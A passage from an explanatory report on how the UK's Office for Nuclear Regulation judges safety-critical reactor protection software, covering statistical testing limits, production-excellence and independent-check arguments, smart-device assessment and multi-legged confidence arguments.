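Cautious statistical methods do not make up for poor records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor in a driverless car that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. It finds that if the records show that the monitor failed but not in which way, an assessor who tries to use them conservatively may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. The equivalent for a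 reactor would be a log that did not distinguish a needless trip from a missed one.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Every figure so far depends on five conditions, and each can fail in its own way.

The simulated demands must follow the operational profile, which means each kind of emergency must come up as often in the tests as it would in service. ONR notes that much of the effort in statistical testing goes into specifying this mix and building the equipment that feeds it to the system. Real emergencies are too rare to provide the profile, so engineers rely on analysis and on software that simulates plant faults. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software says this simulation software needs validating too.

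Giving a type of demand the wrong frequency in the test profile can be as harmful as leaving it out. Suppose the program fails on every leak in one particular pipe. Such leaks make up 1 in 100,000 demands in the profile, but 1 in 1,000 on the plant. The true pfd is then at least 1 in 1,000, yet there is a 63% chance that the 46,050 tests include no such leak and the program passes them all.

The tests must also be independent of each other. If engineers take 4,605 different emergencies and run each one ten times with variations that make no difference to the program, they have effectively run only 4,605 tests, which support a pfd of only 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, used conservative Bayesian inference to model an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent.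 As successes accumulate, this assessor's confidence rises, peaks and then falls, because a very long run of successes could mean either that the system is good or that the tests are too much alike.

Data left over from one test could affect the next, so ONR expects every test to start with the system in an identical state. Testers usually achieve this by resetting the system. But in a real emergency, the system may have been running for months. If a counter in the program overflows after 200 days, no test that begins just after a reset will reveal the fault. A long trial on site would cover part of this gap, and ONR gives the example of a 12-month trial for a class 1 reactor system before active commissioning starts.

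Nobody can check 46,050 results by hand, so engineers need an automatic checker, called an oracle, to determine whether each response was correct. If the oracle misses one failure in ten at random, the supported pfd rises only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.1 in 10,000. Missing a whole type of failure is much worse. An oracle that checks for a trip signal but not its timing will accept every signal that comes too late to protect the fuel.

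Finally, the system in service must be the one that engineers tested. A one-line repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. Even if the program is unchanged, ONR expects the tested configuration to match the one in use, and it expects a justification of the test arrangement where a system has several channels. In a four-channel system, for example, tests on one channel would not exercise the voting between all four. Researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to systems that change. An assessor can carry over some credit from the old version, but only with grounds for believing the new one is at least as good.

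Doubt about any of these conditions limits the confidence that testing can provide. Suppose an assessor is 98% sure that all five conditions hold, and gives the tests no credit if any condition fails. If 46,050 successful tests would give a 99% probability that the system meets the target when all five hold, the assessor's overall figure is 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%. A million more successful tests would bring that figure close to 98%, but no number of tests could raise it above 98%.

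### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers use a failure rate instead of a pfd for equipment that works continuously, such as an aircraft's flight controls. Civil aviation has long required fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Two papers from 1993 argued that testing could not show that software meets such a requirement.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that if a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer with no earlier opinion about it should put the probability of another t hours without failure at t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). To give the program an even chance of surviving another billion hours, the observer must therefore have seen it run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years. By the classical calculation, showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 99% confidence takes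 4.6 billion hours without failure, or about 525,000 years.

Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar result in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

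Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence that might fill the gap. One kind is a record of finding and fixing faults, from which statistical models predict future reliability. In their example, a command and control system had run for 6,380 units of time by its 40th failure and 74,364 by its 130th. Its total running time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure had risen less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Butler and Finelli applied a model of this kind to six experimental programs. They calculated that finding the last fault that kept each program from meeting the flight requirement would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

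Another possible source of evidence is the track record of the development method. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, an observer with no earlier opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give only 92%. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches a formal description, but the description may not match the real plant. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini think it doesn't help nearly enough. To conclude from only a thousand hours of failure-free testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, an observer must more or less believe that before testing starts.

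Reactor protection is an easier case because demands are rare. A system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 that faces one demand a year will fail dangerously about once in 10,000 years, or roughly 10⁻⁸ times per hour. That is within a factor of about ten of the aviation requirement, yet engineers can support it with 46,050 tests because they can skip the months of waiting between demands. Butler and Finelli acknowledged this exception and calculated that a system that receives one input a month could meet the aviation requirement after 16 days of testing, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They warned that slower systems usually take longer to run each test, and that checking the answers also takes time. At ten minutes a test, the same number of tests would take about 260 years.

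Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing plants so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable. They gave British nuclear regulation as an example, citing a 1991 draft guide from the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor. The guide already ruled out assuming a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

### The argument since 1993

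Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject about 20 years after first writing about it. Computers had become so much faster and cheaper that engineers could run very large numbers of tests on simulated equipment, so the main doubt had moved from the number of tests to the trustworthiness of the test equipment and the oracle. Other authors had often credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They replied that they had set none, and they called the idea that one limit applies to all systems "absurd". A nuclear protection system can in principle be a few lines of code with no operating system, while air traffic control is a vast network of programs. This is an argument against treating ONR's figure as a universal limit, though it does not show that any particular system deserves a better one.

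Littlewood and Strigini described two groups of critics. Some experienced engineers reject probabilities for design faults because they think these waste effort and encourage self-deception. Others accept that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ and conclude that aviation is right to certify software without trying. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the two groups disagree about which practices make accidents rarer, which is itself a question about probabilities. They also argued that good development practice is mainly evidence that a program has no faults, rather than that its pfd is below a particular number. Conservative Bayesian inference can directly use an assessor's belief that a program has no faults, as in the example of the 70% assessor.

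Another approach is to make each test more informative. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines random testing with automated proof. In its example, a safety monitor can fail only when its input is 50 or more, which happens in about 0.6% of uses. A proof tool shows in one step that the program follows a single safe path for every smaller input. Testing can then focus on the remaining inputs, where each run is 176 times more informative than a run drawn from all inputs. On programs with rare failures concentrated in particular regions, the method needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain random testing.

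This could make claims beyond 1 in 10,000 much easier to support, but engineers would still need to know how often each input occurs, and an error in this operational profile would undermine a claim as much as before. The current tool also assumes that inputs vary independently, but temperature and pressure in a reactor rise and fall together.

### Numbers or judgement?

International standards differ on how far to rely on such numbers. IEC 61513, the main standard for nuclear instrumentation and control, describes software reliability as "usually a qualitative measure". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but notes that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate this way. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software recommends statistical testing "where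 practicable", a practice that most of its members support but not all apply systematically.

ONR prefers deterministic evidence, quoting IEC 61513 in support, but still highly recommends statistical testing. It limits the method to systems that act on demand, which excludes continuous control systems.

The plant's risk calculation needs a number for the software. A figure like 99% from statistical testing looks more certain than it is, because it leaves out every doubt about the profile and the oracle, and this is the argument for a purely qualitative approach. But without tests, the number comes from experts' opinion of the development work, which also has unstated assumptions and has not been checked against the system's behaviour.

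Testing is also much better at exposing a bad system than at proving that a system is excellent. If the profile and oracle are sound, a system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 has about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of passing 46,050 tests. An expert could easily misjudge a program's pfd by a factor of ten, and the tests would almost certainly reveal the error.

A failure in statistical testing also casts doubt on the earlier checks. The maker has normally reviewed, analysed and tested the program by other means before this testing begins, so a failure on a random demand reveals a fault that all of those checks missed.

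## What must the maker show, and what happens when a device is bought ready-made?

Testing cannot remove every doubt about a protection program, so ONR also asks how its makers built it. Under principle ESS.27 of the SAPs, where a safety system depends heavily on software, the licensee should show that the developers followed appropriate standards and practices at every stage of the work. In its explanation of the principle, ONR divides this argument into two parts. The first, production excellence, is a demonstration that engineers specified, designed, wrote, tested and installed the system to a high standard. The second, independent confidence building measures, is a thorough examination of the finished system by people independent of the supplier, preferably using different methods.

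Each part makes up for a weakness in the other. Guerra and Sheridan, in *Justification of an FPGA-Based System Performing a Category C Function*, point out that a well-structured development process is not direct evidence that a system does what it should. Examining the finished system provides that evidence, but the examiners can miss faults, so their findings are more convincing if there were few faults to begin with. ONR may accept less on one part when the other is strong, but both have to be sound.

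### A shorter rule for 2026

ONR intends to replace ESS.27 with EDS.21, a principle in its consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). Under EDS.21, ONR would ask for "appropriate measures" to manage the risk of systematic faults wherever a safety system relies on software or programmable logic.

The draft keeps both ideas. Makers should still use standards that reflect international consensus and an effective quality management system, and independent assessors should examine both the process and the resulting design. The reliability claimed determines how independent the assessors must be and how much they must examine. But ONR has dropped the names "production excellence" and "confidence building". It has also dropped the list of tests the maker should run, the preference for checking by different methods, the call for extra measures where production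 was weak, and the recommendation of statistical testing.

The SAPs in force in 2012, which Guerra and Sheridan quote, included the two names in the opening clause on software. By the current edition, ONR had moved them to the explanatory text.

The draft also replaces the term "computer-based" systems with "programmable" systems. ONR made this change to recognise that reliability can depend on devices such as field programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. ONR's inspectors already treat these chips as software, so the new wording matches existing practice.

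Shortening the principle need not weaken the requirement, because the detail is in TAG 046. But that guide quotes ESS.27 at length and takes its structure from it, so ONR will have to revise the guide if it adopts the draft principle. ONR had already scheduled the guide's next major review for December 2026. Little will change for makers if ONR keeps the detail in the guide, but if it cuts the detail there as well, a licensee could reasonably argue that ONR no longer recommends statistical testing. ESS.27 applies until ONR publishes the final SAPs.

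### Which standard applies?

ONR does not oblige a maker to follow any particular standard. However, systematic use of recognised standards greatly strengthens the case, and ONR expects the licensee to state which ones the maker used and justify every departure. Five standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) matter most:

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| IEC 61513 | Complete instrumentation and control systems in nuclear power plants, of any safety class: their functions, architecture and overall design |
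| IEC 60880 | Software for category A functions in nuclear power plants |
| IEC 62138 | Software for category B and C functions, with requirements graded between the two |
| IEC 62566 | Chips configured with a hardware description language, for category A functions |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in industry generally, with separate parts on management, hardware and software; ONR uses it for nuclear sites other than power plants |

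These standards have sometimes left gaps. In 2012, Guerra and Sheridan were working on an FPGA for a British gas-cooled reactor. Each of the reactor's 332 fuel channels has a device called a gag that regulates the flow of coolant gas. If a gag vibrates against its surroundings for long enough, it can break and reduce the flow. The FPGA was to detect this vibration and raise an alarm, which is a category C function. The only international standard for such chips in nuclear plants was IEC 62566, which was far too strict for this function.

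Guerra and Sheridan therefore combined requirements from five sources, including a company guideline for software of modest reliability. They weighted each requirement by how much work it involved and how directly it helped show that the system would behave correctly. Because this was the first FPGA-based system of its kind in Britain's civil nuclear industry, it received more scrutiny than a category C function normally would. A new technology can therefore take a lot of work to justify even when its safety role is minor.

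### From specification to code

Production starts with a specification of what the system must do, how quickly and accurately it must do it, and how much data it must handle at the worst moment of an accident. Process engineers, programmers, testers and regulators must all understand this document the same way. For class 1 systems, ONR wants engineers to "animate" the specification where reasonably practicable, which means running it as a simulation. A process engineer who cannot read code can then watch the simulation and notice if the system does the wrong thing.

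The designers then divide the program into modules, each with one clearly defined job. The program should run the same steps in the same order on every cycle, and carry over as little information as possible from one cycle to the next. If its response depends only on recent readings, testers do not have to recreate months of operation to find out how it will behave.

The designers also plan for mistakes that nobody has found. A separate device called a watchdog forces a safe action if the program stops running properly. The program itself checks for impossible or unexpected conditions, a technique called defensive programming. For example, after a program sends a valve the command to close, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software expects the program to allow time for the valve to move, then check that it reads as closed and as not open.

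Most of the rules for writing the code are there to make it easier to check, particularly by static analysis, in which engineers examine a program without running it. These examples come from the Task Force's common position and TAG 046:

| Coding rule | What it makes easier to check |
|---|---|
| No dynamic memory allocation, so the program cannot request more memory as it runs | That the program never runs out of memory or overwrites its own data |
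| No recursion (a routine that calls itself), unless it makes the code simpler | How deeply routines can call one another, and so how much working memory they need |
| A declared maximum number of passes through each loop | That every loop ends |
| Lists of data with a fixed length | That the program never reads or writes past the end of a list |
| No jumps to a location that the program calculates as it runs | Every route the program could take |
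| One entry point and one exit point for each routine | Each routine separately from the rest |
| Few or no interrupts, which suspend one task to run another | The order in which instructions run, and whether one task could alter data that another is using |

Some rules help human readers more than analysis tools. ONR advises programmers not to nest structures more than four deep, to give variables meaningful names, and to avoid "tricks", meaning unintuitive uses of the language. The Task Force wants programmers to put legibility ahead of ease of writing. These rules don't protect against mistakes in the specification.

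### Who tests the system, and how?

Engineers verify each stage of the work by comparing its output with what the previous stage required, for example by comparing the code with the design. They also validate the complete system by testing the hardware and software together against the system's specification.

Software needs more thorough testing than the analogue circuits it replaced. If an analogue circuit responds correctly at 150 and 152 bar, an engineer can be fairly confident about 151 because the circuit's output changes smoothly. A program could be right at 150 and 152 but wrong at 151. The Task Force therefore says testers cannot rely on interpolation when they decide how many tests to run, and must justify the number they choose.

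One measure of thoroughness is how much of the code the tests run. ONR expects pre-delivery tests to run every line at least once. For class 1 and 2 systems, testers should also measure how many branches the tests cover, counting each outcome of a decision as a branch. For class 1, they should also consider paths, which are complete routes through the code. If a routine makes ten independent yes-or-no decisions in a row, two tests can cover every branch, but there are 1,024 paths. With 30 decisions there are more than a billion, which is a good reason to keep modules small.

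Testers validate the software on the same type of hardware that the plant will use. They simulate accidents, overload the system with data and feed it readings outside the expected range. They look especially hard for timing conflicts, which earlier tests cannot fully reveal. They must write down the expected result before each test so that they cannot later convince themselves that a strange result was correct.

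After installation, a test program exercises the hardware repeatedly, typically for 400 hours. The complete system then undergoes its long trial on site, using real plant signals as far as possible. People who did not specify, design or manufacture the system should decide how to demonstrate that it works with the plant.

This is part of a broader rule against engineers checking their own work, which is stricter for higher classes. For class 1, ONR expects a separate department to do the verification and validation, ideally under different managers. For classes 2 and 3, a competent colleague who took no part in the work can do it. The Task Force also requires testers to record significant exchanges with the designers in writing. Those who validate the system may report anomalies but not recommend design changes, since they might then have to judge a solution they had suggested.

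Testers in a separate department may know too little about a system to find its weak points. The department may also still belong to the supplier, with the same delivery date and the same commercial interest in success, so a good test record cannot replace the independent part of the argument.

### Compilers and other tools

A program called a compiler translates the code that programmers write into the machine code that the protection system runs. An error in the compiler could introduce the same fault into all four of the system's channels.

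ONR expects engineers to validate the compiler and use only a safe subset of the programming language. They should use the same compiler version and settings for all the software. If they change to a new version, they must retest everything unless they can show that the machine code is identical. Many compilers can rearrange code to make it run faster, but ONR accepts this only if the changes are simple and provably correct. For class 1 systems, engineers also translate the machine code back into a form they can compare with the specification, which can reveal anything the compiler added or changed.

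Other tools need similar scrutiny, which engineers call qualification. How much they need depends on the harm the tool could do and whether a later step would reveal it. A faulty analysis tool can miss a mistake in the program, though it cannot introduce one as a compiler can. Some tools report only one example of each type of error, so a trivial case may hide a dangerous one until engineers fix the first and run the tool again.

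The tools that turn an FPGA design into a circuit may deserve more suspicion than ordinary compilers. Guerra and Sheridan note that these tools are much more complex than compilers for C, a common programming language, and have far fewer users. Other customers are therefore less likely to have already found faults in the tools.

### What if the records have gaps?

When an assessment of production excellence finds a weakness, the licensee or maker has to carry out a compensating activity aimed at that particular weakness. Guerra, Butler and George, in *Safety Demonstration of a Class 1 Smart Device*, give three examples:

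- If the maker has no formal system for managing versions of its product, it must introduce one.
- If the maker cannot show that its tests covered every requirement, it must trace each requirement to a test and justify any that it did not test directly.
- If the design documents are unavailable, the licensee can analyse the source code, if it can get it, to show that the program does what it should.

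Small gaps may need less work. For instance, ONR suggests that a review of engineers' CVs and qualifications might make up for the lack of a formal staff development programme. A maker can also improve its design documents later, but only if the original work was sound and just badly recorded.

The licensee cannot count compensating work again as an independent check. If it uses a static analysis tool to make up for missing design documents, it may also use static analysis in the independent part of the argument, but ONR would expect something suitably different, such as another tool. Otherwise, any fault that the tool could not detect would go undetected in both parts. The compensating work normally has to come first, because the independent team should examine the final product.

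### When the maker will not share its code

Much of this assumes that the maker is building a system for a nuclear customer and expects an inspection. But power stations also buy ready-made instruments, many of which now contain a microprocessor. ONR calls such an instrument or component a smart device if its functions are limited and the buyer cannot change them, apart from settings such as the measuring range. Smart devices are more accurate than conventional ones and can diagnose some of their own faults. Licensees often have little choice anyway, because the conventional versions are becoming unavailable.

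ESS.27 also applies to ready-made devices, but their makers usually design them for general industry and have little reason to open their files to a nuclear company that may want only a few. The Task Force lists several obstacles: makers want to protect their intellectual property, the assessment takes up their staff's time, they may think an existing certificate should be enough, and an outsider might find something wrong.

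The code can also be much larger than the device's job suggests. The Task Force reports that one smart sensor analysed by the nuclear industry had 16,000 lines of code for the sensor's own functions and another 100,000 for communication over a digital network. The licensee must show that functions it doesn't need for safety cannot interfere with those it does, or assess the unneeded functions just as strictly.

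British licensees developed a shared method, EMPHASIS, for assessing how makers produced these devices. It consists of about 400 questions based on IEC 61508, covering quality management and the development of hardware and software. The maker answers each question briefly and supplies evidence. Guerra and colleagues report that all UK nuclear licensees and ONR have accepted the method. A maker can therefore prepare one set of answers in a form that every British licensee recognises, which matters because each licensee buys so little.

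The questionnaire covers more techniques at higher safety integrity levels (SILs), and the independent checks grow with them. ONR gives this example of a graded approach, but stresses that there is no agreed list and that licensees must justify their own selection:

| Class of device | Level for production excellence | Typical independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | SIL 1 | Tests of the device, commissioning tests, maintenance records, data on earlier use, the maker's reputation, analysis of hardware failures |
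| 2 | SIL 2 | All of the above, plus static and dynamic analysis and review of the source code, and certification by an independent body, with evidence |
| 1 | SIL 3 | All of the above, plus statistical testing, an independent functional safety assessment and a review of the tools |

Even a class 1 smart device is assessed here only to SIL 3, for which Guerra and colleagues give 1 failure in 1,000 demands as the best claim. A claim of 1 in 10,000 requires SIL 4.

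ONR expects licensees to make reasonable efforts to obtain the source code for every class of device. What happens if the maker refuses depends on the reliability the licensee needs. The Task Force recommends a graded approach:

- For a pfd worse than 1 in 100, the licensee may not need the code.
- For 1 in 100, the licensee should analyse the code if it can. Otherwise, it must show that it tried to get it and that no conventional or already justified device is available, and then carry out statistical testing. As a last resort, it can combine different instruments that each meet the weaker requirement, if it can justify treating them as diverse.
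- For 1 in 1,000, the licensee must analyse the code rigorously, and the Task Force offers no alternative.

The fallback is practical for a claim of 1 in 100 because that claim needs only a few hundred failure-free tests. For a claim of 1 in 1,000, a maker's refusal effectively rules the device out.

A maker can cite thousands of devices that have worked for years in other industries, but this is useful evidence only if the maker has good records of failures and the devices ran the same version of the software in similar conditions. The Task Force warns that a new use may trigger parts of the program that have never run before. For example, ten years of measuring steady temperatures in a chemical plant is little evidence of how a sensor would respond to a sudden change in a reactor accident.

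### A temperature transmitter at class 1

Guerra and colleagues, from the British consultancy Adelard, tried the full approach on a class 1 device, the STZ temperature transmitter from Moore Industries, which reads a temperature sensor and converts the result into an electrical current. The work was part of the Generic Design Assessment of Hitachi-GE's boiling water reactor. In this assessment, the UK regulators review a reactor design before they license a particular site. ONR requires designers of new reactors to show that they have a workable way of justifying smart devices.

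Moore Industries spent a few weeks answering the EMPHASIS questions at SIL 3, and the assessors then spent three days at its premises going through the answers with the device's developers. They found a limited number of gaps and thought the company could feasibly address all of them. The assessors also had access to the source code. They tried out independent checks using different tools from the maker's, including static analysis, tests on the device and a mathematical proof that one fairly complex function met its specification. The proof revealed nothing that required a change to the code.

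This was a feasibility study, and the assessors did only enough of each check to show that the check could work. For example, they tested the device with one type of simulated sensor, and they left out its digital communication feature because the maker advises against using it while the device performs a safety function. They did not assess whether the device suited a particular place in the reactor.

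The choice of maker also made success more likely. Moore Industries had been through this kind of assessment before and prepared meticulously, and the assessors said the work went faster than they expected as a result. The study is good evidence that a commercial device can go through a class 1 assessment with a willing and experienced maker, but it doesn't show how many other makers would agree to one.

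Approval covers a particular version of a device for a particular use. A licensee may reuse a general assessment elsewhere on its sites, but ONR expects it to check that the device suits each new job and to do more work if necessary. The licensee also has to watch later purchases. The Task Force warns that a maker may update the software, or even put a microprocessor into a previously conventional model, without the buyer realising. A replacement ordered years later could contain a program that nobody has assessed.

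## What do the independent checks look for, and how much do they add?

The independent confidence building measures normally start when the maker delivers the protection system. By then, the maker's own staff have tested the program for months and corrected every mistake they found. The independent assessors examine the finished program, review how the maker designed and produced it, and check that the maker's tests covered the whole specification. ONR asks for a "searching analysis", so the assessors look for reasons why the system might fail.

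### Planning the checks

The licensee should decide at the start of a project which checks it will commission. All members of the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software require the licensee and regulator to agree at that stage on what evidence the licensee will produce, when and how it will produce it, and how each piece supports the case. An early plan makes it harder to later choose only the checks that the system would pass. It also gives the licensee time to negotiate access to the source code, which a supplier may be less willing to grant once it has the contract.

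ONR aims to settle the list of checks for the whole project, though a licensee may have to consider a new technique that appears later if it could greatly improve safety. For ready-made devices, the licensee may not know which programming language the maker used until it has begun assessing how the device was made, so it has to choose some of the checks after that.

The independent checks are more informative when done on the final product, because any mistake they find has escaped every check the maker had. Mistakes found in a half-finished program reveal less about the maker, who might still have caught them. But late corrections are expensive and can delay the plant, so ONR lets a licensee argue for starting earlier, on code that has already passed the maker's independent verification.

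### Who checks whom?

Four groups examine the software. The supplier's verifiers work for the company that built it, though often in a separate department. The licensee's assessors must be independent of both the supplier and the people who specified the system. ONR expects these assessors to choose their own methods, justify how thoroughly they do each task and, where reasonably practicable, use different methods from the supplier's, including a different static analysis tool.

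For class 1 systems, and sometimes class 2, another group judges whether the chosen checks together are adequate. They might notice that three teams had studied the code but none had examined its timing. This group must be independent of the assessors, who would find it hard to say that their own work was not enough.

ONR's inspectors then judge the safety case, usually by examining a sample of it. The licensee must report the assessors' findings in the case and explain how it resolved each one, in enough detail for someone else to audit.

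The assessors are less independent of the licensee than of the supplier. ONR's guide bars anyone who wrote the specification from the team, but it does not bar all licensee staff. The licensee also pays for the checks and wants the plant to run. This makes the adequacy review and ONR's own sampling more important.

### What each check can find

The program below is an invented example in simplified code. According to its specification, it should average the readings from all working pressure sensors, trip the reactor if the average is 130 bar or lower, and log the result.

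```
 1  total = 0
 2  count = 0
 3  for each sensor
 4      if the sensor is working
 5          total = total + its reading
 6          count = count + 1
 7  average = total / count
 8  if average < 130
 9      trip = YES
10  return trip
11  write trip to the log
```

The example would pass many ordinary tests, but it contains four mistakes. This table shows what each technique would reveal in the example. ONR names most of these techniques.

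| Check | How it works | What it finds here | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-flow analysis | Maps every order in which the lines can run | Line 11 never runs, because line 10 ends the routine | A wrong calculation in a well-ordered program |
| Data-flow analysis | Traces where the program sets and uses each value | If the average is 130 or more, line 10 returns a value that nothing has set | A wrong value that the program sets and uses in the right order |
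| Run-time error analysis | Looks for operations the computer cannot carry out properly | If no sensor is working, line 7 divides by zero | A legal operation that gives the wrong answer |
| Comparison of code with specification | Checks by reading or mathematical proof that the code does what the specification says | Line 8 ignores an average of exactly 130 | A mistake in the specification |
| Comparison of source code with compiled program | Translates the machine code back and compares it with the source | Nothing, unless the compiler made a mistake | Any mistake already in the source code |
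| Stress and negative testing | Overloads the running system or feeds it inputs it should never receive | A test with every sensor out of order exposes line 7 | Any condition the testers do not try |

The mistake in line 10 shows why testing alone is not enough. When nothing has set the value of "trip", the program returns whatever was already in that part of memory. On a test bench this might always be zero, which the system reads as "no trip", so every test gives the right answer. After months of operation, the same memory could hold a different value and cause the system to shut the reactor down for no reason.

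Line 7 is more dangerous because it divides by zero if all the sensors have failed. Some computers stop when this happens, and a watchdog can then force a trip. Others carry on with a meaningless average that never counts as below 130, so the program would not order a trip.

If the reactor actually needed to trip at 135 bar, the program would still be unsafe after the maker corrected all four mistakes. Every check in the table could pass, because the code would match its specification. ONR therefore also expects the assessors to examine whether the specification is adequate, which requires them to understand the plant as well as the code.

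ONR expects the comparison with the compiled program for class 1 systems. It could reveal, for example, that the compiler had turned "less than" in line 8 into "greater than". Engineers can use a tool to convert the machine code into readable instructions, then translate these into a mathematical form and prove that they are equivalent to the source code or specification. ONR lets the licensee count this work towards either production excellence or the independent checks.

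ONR's guide does not give a detection rate for any of these techniques, so an assessor who finds nothing wrong cannot say what share of possible mistakes the analysis has ruled out. If a technique leaves a lot of uncertainty, ONR advises the licensee to consider adding a different one.

### How the checks grow with the safety class

The expected static analysis becomes more thorough as more depends on the system, and each class adds to the one below. ONR gives the techniques in this table as examples.

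| Class | Static analysis | Separate review of the set of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Design review | Not specifically expected |
| 2 | Control-flow and data-flow analysis | Sometimes |
| 1 | Boundary values, formal inspections and run-time errors | Yes |

In the short program, the class 2 analysis would reveal the mistakes in lines 10 and 11, which are mostly a nuisance. The mistakes in lines 7 and 8 could prevent a trip. Run-time error analysis and boundary value analysis look for these mistakes directly, but they appear only at class 1. A class 2 assessor might still find the mistakes by reading or running the code, but has less reason to be sure of finding them.

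The amount of checking also depends on what the maker provides. A licensee may justify a class 3 device without seeing its source code, if it does enough other tests. But if the licensee can obtain the code, ONR expects it to analyse the code as far as practicable. A maker that shares its code may therefore face closer scrutiny than one that refuses, although the scrutiny produces a stronger case.

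### What if the checks find many faults?

If the assessors find a significant number of faults, ONR doubts the quality of the production process, which weakens the whole case. As well as correcting the faults, the licensee must re-examine that process thoroughly to establish whether similar mistakes occurred elsewhere. It must then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system meets its safety requirements.

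Suppose, for example, that the assessors find 80% of the faults in the delivered program. If they find two, it probably contained two or three, so at most one is likely to remain. If they find 40, it probably contained about 50, so about ten remain after the maker has corrected all 40. The second program is still much worse after twenty times as many corrections, and the maker may have introduced new faults while correcting the others.

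In practice nobody knows the 80% figure, and ONR does not say how many faults count as significant. Inspectors have to consider the kind of faults as well as the number. Thirty misleading comments in the code may matter less than one missing trip, particularly if that trip was in the specification and the maker's reviewers and testers all overlooked its absence.

This rule also gives the licensee an incentive to choose lenient checks, because the licensee pays for them and a very thorough assessor could find enough faults to delay the project by a year. Agreeing the checks at the outset, and having other people review whether they are adequate, makes it harder to do this.

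### Do two arguments justify more confidence than one?

ONR assumes that evidence of good production and a successful independent examination are more convincing together than either would be alone. Researchers at City University in London tried to calculate how much more, in work partly funded by British nuclear operators. They call an argument that combines separate lines of reasoning a multi-legged argument, and each line of reasoning a leg. Their examples combine testing with mathematical proof, which does not exactly match ONR's two parts, but both raise the question of how the doubts about each leg combine.

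*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) starts with the assumptions behind each leg of the argument. In one example, an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the tests do not represent real use. Even if they do, the limited number of tests leaves a 10% doubt about the claim. If the claim is treated as false whenever the assumptions are wrong, the doubt is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, so the tests alone justify 81% confidence in the claim.

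The other leg is a proof that the program matches its specification. The proof would establish the claim if the specification were right, but the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, so the proof alone justifies 90% confidence. If the doubts about the two legs are independent, the assessor can multiply them, which leaves a doubt of 0.19 × 0.1, or 1.9%, and raises confidence to 98.1%.

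A second set of tests would add much less confidence than the proof. Even if its assumptions were independent of the first set's, confidence would rise only from 81% to 89.1%. This figure rests on Bloomfield and Littlewood's cautious assumption that two sound sets of tests are worth no more than one. The small gain is an argument for ONR's preference for different methods.

However, the doubts are unlikely to be independent. An engineer who misunderstands the plant may write a wrong specification and also choose unrealistic tests. If the chance that both sets of assumptions are wrong is 5% instead of 1%, the same reasoning gives only 94.5% confidence. Unlimited testing could raise that to 95% at most, because more tests cannot remove a doubt that affects both legs. If the test assumptions are wrong whenever the specification is wrong, the tests leave confidence at 90%.

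Using different people does not guarantee independence either. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research on measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. Physicists around the world repeated and reviewed one another's work, yet for more than a century they overestimated how accurate their results were.

### When good news reduces confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a fuller model in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. In it, an assessor wants to know whether a system's pfd is below 1 in 1,000. The system passes 4,602 tests, and a verification finds that it matches its specification. The assessor assigns probabilities to whether the specification is right, whether the oracle that judges the tests is right, and how reliable the program is. Littlewood and Wright conservatively assume that a program always passes verification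 if the specification is wrong, and always passes its tests if the oracle is wrong.

In one example, the assessor thinks that the specification and the oracle are each 80% likely to be right and that they tend to be wrong together. The remaining doubt is 12% with verification alone, 7.4% with testing alone and 6.2% with both. Adding verification to testing therefore removes only about a sixth of the doubt that remains after testing.

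A second example gives a much better result, with 12% doubt from either leg alone and 4.5% from both. Littlewood and Wright call it "reasonably plausible", but its figures imply that the assessor holds a strange belief, that the oracle is 71% likely to be right if the specification is wrong and only 38% likely if the specification is right. Expecting the two to go wrong together would be more natural. If these probabilities are changed to 29% and 62%, which keeps the overall chance of a correct oracle at 50%, the model's formula gives a combined doubt of about 9%. The second leg then removes about a quarter of the doubt instead of almost two thirds.

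The model can also produce a stranger result, in which a successful check makes the case weaker:

| Evidence | Confidence that the pfd is better than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful verification | 96.59% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

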